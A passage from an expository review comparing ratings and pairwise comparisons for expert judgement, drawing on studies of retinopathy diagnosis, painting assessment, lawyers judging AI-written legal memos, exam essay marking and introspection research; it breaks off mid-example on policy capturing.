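Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, had six specialists, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, classify 34 photographs and also compare them in pairs. Their classifications agreed poorly, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27. (Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and near misses lower it less than large disagreements do.) For one pair of specialists, it was only 0.06.

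The researchers turned each specialist's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which was designed to rate chess players. It raises an item's score more when the item wins a comparison against a high-scoring item than against a low-scoring one. Correlations between pairs of specialists' rankings averaged 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74.

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues explain the disagreement in a companion paper, also called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*. Eight specialists classified photographs, which the researchers arranged by average classification. Each specialist had a consistent bias, as if they all saw the same continuum of severity but put the cutoffs between categories in different places.

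Different diagnostic cutoffs alone can produce very low agreement. Two doctors could rank ten photographs in the same order, but one might diagnose plus disease in the worst two and the other in the worst seven. They would give the same diagnosis for only five of the ten, and their unweighted kappa would be about 0.19.

The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 therefore reflects a real difference between the tasks, but it exaggerates the advantage of comparing. Kappa falls when doctors draw the line in different places and a correlation mostly does not, so correlating the doctors' classifications would also have hidden much of their disagreement. Averaging the specialists' classifications produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons, so the classifications together contained nearly the same order.

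*Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) found less initial disagreement than earlier work had. In that study, 34 specialists from the committee behind the disease's international classification judged 30 photographs for plus disease. The average weighted kappa between pairs of specialists was 0.67, and the average correlation was 0.88.

Ranking the photographs may not take much expertise. On a larger set of 100 photographs, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.97 among a group that included non-specialist graders. It may be harder to decide how severe the changes must be for a diagnosis of plus disease, and comparisons don't answer that question.

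### The same experts judging the same paintings

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings measured agreement the same way for both formats. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five qualities, including composition, colouring and overall quality. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. In 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality, the experts' rankings agreed better on average when they came from comparisons than from ratings.

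However, each expert rated a painting only once on each quality and compared it with others about 24 times. A ranking from comparisons averages out more of the expert's random errors, so it might agree better with other experts' rankings even if each comparison were no more reliable than a rating.

To control for this, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. A painting rated 4 counted as beating one rated 3, and two paintings rated 4 were tied. They then measured agreement on each pair, before any averaging. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the choices derived from ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in the real comparisons and 29% in the derived choices.

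The larger number of comparisons was therefore not the whole explanation, and the five-point scale may have been part of it. Two experts who both slightly prefer the first of two paintings can still give different ratings, with one scoring them 4 and 4, a tie, and the other 4 and 3. A finer scale might have reduced such disagreements.

The researchers also checked how many experts each method needs. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The equivalent figure for ratings was 0.791. With three experts, the correlations were 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for ratings. The same number of experts therefore came closer to the full group's ranking by comparing than by rating, but comparing took the 15 experts about 108 hours in total, while rating took only about 7. The study does not show how well the ratings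 would have done if the experts had spent another 100 hours repeating them.

The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they started comparing, which may have made their comparisons more consistent. But before rating, they also studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time, which should have helped them use the scale in the same way.

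It did not help enough. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. A high or low score from these experts often said more about the expert than about the painting. (The researchers still found a use for the ratings, as anchors for the final ranking.)

The experts were also fairly consistent with themselves when comparing. When they saw some pairs again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert.

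A much smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results for a more ordinary task. Eight people judged how well captions matched images. On average, they were faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating, but eight people are too few to establish how large the difference is.

### Legal work with an intended order

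For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created items whose order of quality they had decided in advance. They started with 30 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had designed to resemble work at large law firms. One was to write a memo to a company's general counsel about what would happen to employees' shares in a merger. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote answers to each task at three levels. Depending on the level, its instructions called for excellent, good or intermediate work in the same six respects, such as precision, completeness and nuance.

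In the study, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience switched between scoring and comparing after every task. For one task, a lawyer scored an answer from each level using a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For the next, the lawyer saw three answers two at a time and chose the better one in each pair.

The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half a match. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 19 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing was also faster. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

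Yang and colleagues also pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task to rank the three levels, then correlated that ranking with the intended order. The difference between the two methods looks much larger on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

Most of this contrast comes from pooling. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better level, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but if each has a 54.2% chance, it will be right only about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 points between individual judgements becomes a gap of 29 points between groups. The actual results were similar. The pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, and the pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.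 A correlation across only three levels exaggerates the contrast further, because swapping two neighbouring levels cuts it from 1 to 0.5.

Pooling also can't remove an error that everyone shares, and all the lawyers who scored a task used the same rubric. If the rubric's criteria don't give points for what makes one level better than another, adding more lawyers won't fix the ranking. On any single criterion, answers from two different levels received the same score about three quarters of the time.

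The relevant figure for a firm that asks one partner to compare two memos is 66.9%. It depends on the intended order of the answers being right, and the evidence for that is limited. An experienced attorney judged that the levels resembled realistic differences in associates' work, but another language model, GPT-5.4, preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs, so some of the choices counted as lawyers' mistakes may have been correct.

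### Length and the choice of rival

A more serious problem is that the better answers were also longer. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The "excellent" answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers now preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

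The researchers separated the effect of length from everything else with a simple model, in percentage points:

preference before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

preference after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is the advantage associated with being longer, and Q is the advantage from all other differences. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance. If the answers were equally long, the model implies that the lawyers would prefer the excellent one 57% of the time.

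This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share that length does not explain. The model also assumes that length helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed nothing else. But a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer it. The amount of extra length seemed to matter little in the original comparisons, where the lawyers matched the intended order 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

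The lawyers did not score the rewritten answers with the rubrics, and longer answers may have had an advantage in rubric scoring too, since they have more chances to satisfy each criterion. So the 57% doesn't show that comparing is only three points better than using a rubric.

Another limitation is that the lawyers who scored answers used rubrics with 2 to 26 criteria, so they judged each answer in parts as well as on its own. Either difference could explain why the rubrics did worse, and checking many criteria would naturally take longer. The experiment therefore doesn't test comparing against the kind of rating discussed so far, a single mark out of ten. Lawyers who gave each answer one overall mark might have been as fast and accurate as those who compared. The painting experts did give a single score for overall quality, so their results are better evidence of how comparing differs from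 giving a single mark.

The advantage of comparing was also smallest among the most senior lawyers. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched the intended order 74% of the time with comparisons and 56% with rubrics. For those with at least 20 years, the figures were 56% and 51%. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so their smaller advantage may be due to chance. Other possible explanations are that they were less impressed by length or cared about qualities that the instructions to the model left out.

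## When ratings do as well or better

Some of the advantage of comparing may come from how researchers collect and analyse the judgements. A comparison study usually gathers a dozen or more judgements of each item and combines them with a statistical model, whereas a rating often comes from one person and is used without adjustment. When researchers at an English exam organisation treated ratings the same way as comparisons, the ratings did at least as well in most of their tests.

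### More judgements or better judgements?

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) reused 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. In one earlier study, 16 examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, about 13 times per essay. In another, 17 different examiners had each used a mark scheme to mark all 150 essays out of 40.

With both sets of judgements, the researchers could build *pseudo-comparisons* from the marks. If a judge had compared essay 131 with essay 20, the researchers looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given those two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then turned the real comparisons and the pseudo-comparisons into scores in the same way. If seeing two essays side by side improves people's judgement, the real comparisons should produce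 better scores.

Nobody knows the true quality of the essays, so the researchers correlated each set of scores with the students' marks in English language coursework and in a separate English literature qualification.

| How the essays were scored | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, standardised | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
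| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, standardised | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| About 13 real comparisons | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| About 13 pseudo-comparisons | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons predicted the students' other results better than a single mark did. But pseudo-comparisons did about as well as real ones, so Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". They attribute the advantage over single marking to the number of judgements and the statistical model. Adjusting single marks for each examiner's leniency (standardising) gave part of the same benefit without extra judgements.

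Both marks in a pseudo-comparison come from the same examiner, so constant leniency cancels out, but shifts in the examiner's standard between essays do not. These examiners' standards may have shifted very little, or their slower, more detailed reading may have made up for the shifts.

The study is less clear about time. The comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted students' results only as well as marking every essay twice. However, the seven minutes per mark is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, while software recorded the time for comparisons. Also, only about 125 students had results to predict, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

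Comparing and marking seem to have rewarded much the same things. The scores from comparisons had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the 0.85 that the researchers would expect if both methods measured exactly the same skills. Comparing also didn't favour long essays any more than marking did, so the lawyers who preferred longer answers might have done so even if they had rated them.

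Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, studied individual choices before any model had combined them. For 20 sets of comparisons of exam scripts, Gill tested whether the examiners' choices or the choices implied by the original marks better matched the students' results on other papers in the same subject. The marks did better in 16 sets. In one set of 517 comparisons of English papers, the correlation was 0.57 for the examiners' choices and 0.66 for the marks. The marks did better even though the two scripts in a pair had usually been marked by different examiners, so differences in leniency didn't cancel out.

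The 20 sets are not independent, because many come from the same few exercises, and three of the four exceptions involve one geography paper. The students' other papers had also been marked in the conventional way, which may have favoured the marks if examiners reward different skills when they compare than when they mark. Gill also mentions an earlier study in which examiners were better at relative than at absolute judgements. Those examiners had to make their absolute judgements without a mark scheme, so a good mark scheme may explain the different results.

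### Quick ratings by several people

Marking with a detailed scheme is slow, so exam boards in England typically use one marker per essay. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, looked for a method quick enough to let several people judge each essay. Fifteen experienced markers of an English exam tried up to three methods:

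- In *paired comparison*, they chose the better of two essays. Each essay appeared in 20 pairs.
- In *rank ordering*, they put packs of ten essays in order. Each essay appeared in eight packs.
- In *levels-only marking*, they chose one of six described levels for content and organisation and one of four for technical accuracy, or gave no credit. The two levels added up to a mark out of ten. Ten of the markers used this method, and five of them marked each essay.

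The usual mark scheme has the same levels, but the marker must also pick a mark within the chosen level, such as 13, 14, 15 or 16 for the highest level of technical accuracy. Earlier research had found that picking this mark is difficult and slow, and that leaving it out loses little information.

Each method had its own 150 essays, so that nobody could work faster by remembering an essay from another method. The three sets had the same distribution of original marks. The researchers checked quality against each student's mark for a similar essay in another exam. They also removed judgements at random to estimate how well each method would have worked with fewer.

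| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61 to 0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
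| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Paired comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

(The largest numbers for comparison and ranking are not whole because the researchers discarded the work of one marker whose judgements fitted the model badly.)

Three levels-only marks took about as long as one conventional mark and predicted the other essay significantly better. Paired comparison could do equally well, but it needed ten judgements per essay and nearly twice as many hours as levels-only marking. Each comparison took only slightly longer than a levels-only mark (3.7 minutes on average, against 3.1), but a choice between two essays contains less information than a mark out of ten, so the markers had to make many more of them.

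With enough judgements, comparisons predicted the other essay as well as levels-only marks did. The study is therefore evidence that comparing takes more time, but not that it gives worse results. The evidence about quality is imprecise. None of the differences in prediction between the three new methods was statistically significant, and using different essays for each method made differences harder to detect. Rank ordering may look worse than it is, because conventional marks also predicted least well on the essays it was used for. The reliability figures come from different formulas, so they are safer to compare within a method than between methods.

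Marking the other essay with a mark scheme does not seem to have biased the test in favour of marks. Walland and Benton report that a follow-up study scored that essay by paired comparison instead and found no difference in how well comparisons predicted its score.

*Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin published by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found that comparing saves time. Paired comparison matched the predictive accuracy of double marking "with significantly less time invested", according to Schools Week's *new method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*. Benton and Gallacher found the reverse. The answer may depend on how long the marking takes, since comparing can be quicker than detailed marking by two people but slower than levels-only marking.

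### The argument from psychology

Many education researchers justify comparative judgement by claiming that people are better at comparing than at rating. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) object in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that these researchers rarely give evidence beyond citing Thurstone or Laming, whose work supports the claim less well than the citations suggest.

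Thurstone had people compare things they could take in almost at once, such as short statements and samples of handwriting. Someone who compares two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, so they may judge both against a standard in their head, which comparing was supposed to make unnecessary. Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal", and argued that exams should only contain questions that can be marked objectively.

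Kelly and colleagues also think it is inconsistent to justify a method with a psychological theory and then say, as one leading advocate has, that the theory is unnecessary because the method works.

Kelly and colleagues criticize the evidence that advocates have cited, but they do not show that the claim is false. They think better evidence probably exists in other fields. The experiments on tones and on facts such as city distances are examples, but they used simple items and, for the facts, untrained people. The exam studies suggest that the advantage can disappear when trained people use a familiar mark scheme.

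The other target of the critique is what Kelly and colleagues call *intrinsic validity*. This is the idea that comparisons by experts must be valid, because good work is whatever the relevant experts collectively recognise as good. They raise several problems:

- Researchers rarely say who counts as an expert, and sometimes report that untrained people do nearly as well.
- Researchers often discard the judgements of "misfitting" judges, who disagree with the rest. That is hard to defend if the method is valid because it combines different expert views.
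- Two groups can each be consistent and still want different things. When pupils and teachers compared the same explanations of a chemistry experiment, both groups produced reliable scales (0.89 and 0.87), but pupils valued factual recall more and teachers valued scientific explanation.
- A student who loses a university place because of a low score cannot find out what was wrong with the work.

Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement*, a post on a university blog. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for reforming exams, but deny that they ever relied on it. They argue that they wouldn't have run so many studies to test validity if they had taken it for granted. In those studies, scores from comparisons generally correlated with other measures of the same knowledge, though often only modestly. People without mathematical training were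 unreliable when they compared advanced mathematical work, and agreed only modestly with mathematicians, so expertise seems to matter.

When researchers used comparisons to score primary school pupils' mathematics, the pupils' writing skills predicted the scores as well as their numeracy did.

The reply shows convincingly that researchers can test the validity of comparisons and that comparisons often pass. It does not address the psychological claim, because evidence that comparisons are valid doesn't show that ratings of the same work would be less valid.

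A year later, Jones (2024) took up that claim in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, citing an experiment in which secondary school pupils assessed one another's work (Jones and Wheadon, 2015, *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*). The average correlation between assessors was −0.02 for absolute judgements, which is effectively no agreement, and 0.86 for comparisons. Scores from comparisons normally combine several judgements of each piece of work, so the two figures may not be directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

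These pupils had no training or assessment criteria, so they had little to keep their ratings consistent. Their results are compatible with those of the examiners, whose marks worked well because they had both. Jones also accepts some of the critique, including that researchers should be clearer about who counts as an expert and that advocates, Jones among them, have written most of the literature. But Jones again attributes the claim that people are poor at absolute judgements to Thurstone's law, which is the loose use of theory that Kelly and colleagues criticise.

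### Standardising each rater's scores

An earlier study found that ratings can match comparisons even when the raters are not professional markers. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students to judge machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better of the two or stating no preference.

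In the study of research ideas, people agreed with one another about equally well whether they rated the ideas or compared them in pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.231 for the ratings and 0.239 for the pairs. Standardising each student's ratings raised their alpha to 0.282.

To *standardise* a set of ratings, a researcher subtracts the rater's average from each one and divides by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely that person's ratings spread:

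standardised rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose two partners in a law firm rate the same four memos out of ten. The lenient partner's ratings average 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The strict partner's ratings average 4 and are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.24.

| Memo | Lenient partner | Strict partner | Lenient, standardised | Strict, standardised |
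|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 7 | 5 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 6 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The partners' original ratings differ for every memo, and by five points for memo D, which both rate lowest. After standardising, their ratings match exactly for A and D. The ratings for B and C still differ, as they should, because the partners put those two memos in a different order.

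This matters most when each memo has only one reader. If the lenient partner had rated only D and the strict one only C, D would have scored higher, 6 to 5, even though both partners prefer C. Adjusting each score for the partner's usual average and spread would put the memos in the right order.

Standardising assumes that each rater saw work of about the same quality. If the strict partner received worse memos, standardising would hide a real difference. It also needs more than a handful of ratings per person to estimate their average and spread. It can't correct a rater whose standards change during the day, or raters whose scales differ in more complicated ways, like some of Wang and Shah's reviewers. Because every rater's average becomes zero, the standardised scores no longer show whether the work was any good.

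In the translation study, students also judged some items twice. Those who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves (an average alpha of 0.509) than those who rated (0.401). With only 30 students, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If it is real, comparing made students more consistent with themselves but not with one another. Some may have cared more about grammar and others about meaning, for instance. Kreutzer and colleagues note that pairs were hard to judge when the two translations were similar or similarly bad, and that choices between pairs can't be standardised as ratings can.

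They also used the judgements to train models that predict the quality of new translations. Predictions from the model trained on ratings correlated more strongly, in the expected direction, with an automatic measure of translation errors (0.22) than those from the model trained on pairs (0.13). Both correlations are weak, and 800 translations are very few for this purpose. The agreement figures also need some caution, because the researchers used one version of alpha for ratings and another for pairs.

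### When people can use numbers well

A number is easier to use when its unit means the same to everyone, as hours and metres do. An engineer who estimates that a repair will take six hours can later check the estimate against the actual time, but can't check a rating of 6 out of 10 for the quality of the repair plan in the same way.

However, a familiar unit is not enough. The online workers who estimated distances between cities so badly knew what a mile was, but they probably had little practice estimating such distances in miles.

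Where there is no physical unit, describing each point on the scale can help, but raters also need shared practice to make one person's 4 mean the same as another's. The level descriptions in Walland and Benton's study are not very precise. One level requires a "wide range" of sentence structures and the next an "ambitious range". They probably worked because every marker had at least four years' experience of teaching English and had marked this type of exam for the past three years. The painting experts used their scale very differently from one another, even though they had reference paintings for each score.

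Frequent feedback helps people learn what their numbers should mean. Weather forecasters did unusually well in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review. They find out within a day or so whether it rained, so they can soon tell if they are overconfident. A lawyer who predicts the results of a few months-long trials a year learns much more slowly. But feedback doesn't overcome every limit, since Pollack's listeners had it after every tone and still made mistakes.

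When some experts give better numbers than others, researchers can measure whose numbers to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that mixes the questions of interest with *seed questions*, whose answers the researcher knows but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they judge the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

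If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert whose ranges miss the true answer on eight of the 20 questions scores close to zero.

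An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also gives credit for narrow ranges. When it combines the experts' answers to the real questions, it weights each expert by the product of the two scores. This works for a quantity like the failure rate of a valve, but it is harder to apply to the quality of legal memos, because few questions about that have known answers.

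People who are not used to stating probabilities may do better if they compare outcomes first. Por and Budescu (2017) tested this in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*. Participants compared pairs of possible outcomes, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises and a sunny day on which it falls, and said which was more likely and by what ratio. The researchers calculated probabilities from these ratios.

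Suppose a lawyer thinks a case is twice as likely to settle as to end in a win, and four times as likely to settle as to end in a loss. The lawyer also says a win is three times as likely as a loss, although the first two answers imply that it is only twice as likely. The method smooths out such inconsistencies by taking the geometric mean of each row of ratios:

| | Compared with settling | Compared with winning | Compared with losing | Geometric mean | Probability |
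|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Win | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Lose | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean for settling is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Dividing each mean by the sum of the three means gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

In both of their studies, probabilities calculated this way were significantly more accurate than the ones people stated directly. Por's earlier dissertation, *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (2013), found that comparing made people with poor numeracy more accurate. Someone used to working with numbers, such as a weather forecaster, might therefore gain less from it.

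These results support asking people to compare outcomes, but they don't support using order alone, because participants had to say how much more likely one outcome was than another, which is cardinal information. The calculation also works only if the list covers every possible outcome.

### Testing both formats before choosing

The evidence does not favour one format for every task, so a small trial of both is worth running before taking up much of the experts' time. The ratings in the trial should be as quick as possible, because testing comparisons only against a rubric with 20 criteria would not show whether rating itself is the problem. Benton and Gallacher suggest an intuitive score from 1 to 10, adjusted statistically afterwards. Walland and Benton's levels are another option.

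Suppose a law firm wants to test ratings against pairwise comparisons, using 40 memos and eight partners. Using the same memos for both formats makes the results easier to compare, but partners will be faster the second time they see a memo. The firm can avoid this by randomly dividing the memos into two halves. Four partners rate the first half and compare pairs from the second, while the other four do the reverse. Every memo is then judged in both formats, but no partner sees the same memo in both.

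1. **Repeat some judgements.** A few weeks later, each partner rates five of the same memos again and compares ten of the same pairs, with the order of each pair reversed. This shows how well partners agree with themselves in each format.
2. **Measure agreement in the same way.** The firm can convert each partner's ratings into choices, as Benton and Gallacher did, and count how often partners agree on the same pairs. It should not rely on the reliability figures that come with each method. In Benton and Gallacher's data, a version of comparison that chose its pairs adaptively had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but predicted students' other results less well.
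3. **Check against known answers.** The firm may know which memos led a client to come back with questions, or which ones contained a mistake that someone found later. If it has no such records, it can add an error to a copy of a memo and see whether partners who haven't seen the original judge the copy to be worse. This only tests whether they notice that kind of error.
4. **Compare accuracy for the same number of hours.** If a rating takes five minutes and a comparison takes eight, ten hours will pay for 120 ratings or 75 comparisons. That is three ratings per memo, or just under four comparisons. The firm can draw many random samples of these sizes from the trial data, turn each sample into scores, and see which format's scores match the known answers better on average.

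For the last step, the firm should use the full ratings, standardised if necessary, because converting them into choices loses information. It should also count the time spent writing descriptions of each level and training partners to use them, although it can spread that time over all the memos it rates later.

A trial of this size can detect only a large difference between the two formats. If they perform similarly, the firm can choose based on what it needs to know. Ratings are better if it must decide whether a memo is good enough to send.

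## What comparisons capture of an expert's tacit knowledge

When experts explain how they judge, they may leave out much of what they rely on and sincerely name things that make no difference to their judgements. A law firm that wants to pass on its partners' judgement could still ask them what makes a memo good, instead of having them rate or compare memos, because a written rule is easier to teach and to argue with than a set of choices.

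### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration that people can be unaware of what influences their choices. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

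Their other small studies had similar results. In one, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, but some of them read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected them, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who had first read the version without it predicted almost exactly the same thing.

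Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a judgement by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. An outsider could apply the same theory just as well. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right. A lawyer who says that a memo "gets to the point" may only be repeating what people commonly say about good memos.

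These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit that they were no better than the participants at predicting what would affect the judgements. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, also objects that the stockings study is about the causes of a decision, and that people might still be able to observe the process of deciding. Even if they can, that doesn't help the law firm much, because the firm wants to know which features of a memo cause a partner to prefer it.

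Nisbett and Wilson's article drew many replies, including the objection that people sometimes have access to the causes of their judgements. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called it perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, but knew of no experimental research programme continuing its work. The strongest challenge to Nisbett and Wilson comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

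The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The correlations were almost as high without the people whose task was easy because they had used only one attribute. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned money for accuracy, but they were worse at working out the weights than the person who had chosen. People therefore seem to have some private knowledge of their reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson had denied.

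However, the nine attributes were already listed in words on the screen, whereas a partner reviewing a memo has no such list. People may be good at reporting how much they care about features that someone else has named, but unable to name those features on their own.

Professional chemists did much worse. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to go through about 4,000 small molecules and select those worth developing towards a drug. The researchers then built a statistical model of each chemist's selections. On average, the chemists said they had considered about eight properties, but about two were enough to predict their selections. One chemist's selections depended mainly on the size of the molecule, which that chemist had not mentioned. Across the group, the properties chemists named had no systematic relation to those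 in their models.

A chemist may have considered more than two properties even if a model needs only two to predict their selections. If large molecules also tend to be complex, a model can predict the selections from size alone, even if the chemist was looking at complexity. Kutchukian and colleagues did use simulated selections to check that their method could detect at least four properties. The chemists seem to have known how strict they were, but not which criteria they were applying. Those who said they had picked only the best molecules accepted 13% on average, while those who said they had rejected only the worst accepted 61%.

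Some of these mismatches may come from how researchers measure the qualities people say they value. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated thousands of answers. People who placed more value on a quality did not favour answers that scored higher on the textual feature used to measure it, but they did favour answers from systems that other people perceived as strong on that quality. So a partner who says "I like memos that get to the point" may be describing a real impression, even if no count of words or paragraphs matches it. A junior lawyer still can't learn from that description how to create it.

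### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking for reasons may also make the judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who wrote about their studies and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams.

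Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and base their ratings on those. The students' ratings did match the reasons they had written down.

In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than did students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute is much like filling in a rubric, and Wilson and Schooler suggest it makes the options seem more alike. This may partly explain why lawyers with long rubrics so often gave the same score to memos of different quality.

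There are several reasons to doubt that the jam experiment shows that thinking harms judgement:

- Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have been relying on a poor memory of the taste. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to settle the matter.
- Students may have made their ratings fit their reasons because they thought the researchers would check.
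- The students had no vocabulary for describing jam, whereas professional tasters do. A senior lawyer has spent decades explaining to junior colleagues what is wrong with their drafts.

The last point limits what the experiment can show about experts. Still, a firm can easily collect each choice before asking for the reason. It could also have partners make one set of choices without giving reasons, to check whether explaining changes what they choose.

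### Working out the rule from choices

If experts can't state their rule, a researcher can try to infer it from what they choose. Psychologists call this *policy capturing*. A judge's *policy* is the regular way in which their judgements depend on the features of what they are judging. For the law firm, it would work like this:

1. Collect a partner's choices between many pairs of memos that differ in as many ways as possible.
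2. Record features of each memo, such as its length and whether it opens with the answer.
3. Fit a model that predicts the choices from the differences between the two memos' features.
4. Test the model on pairs that it has not yet seen.

Suppose the fitted model for one partner is

log-odds that A wins = 1.5 × (A opens with the answer − B opens with the answer) − 0.2 × (pages in A − pages in B)

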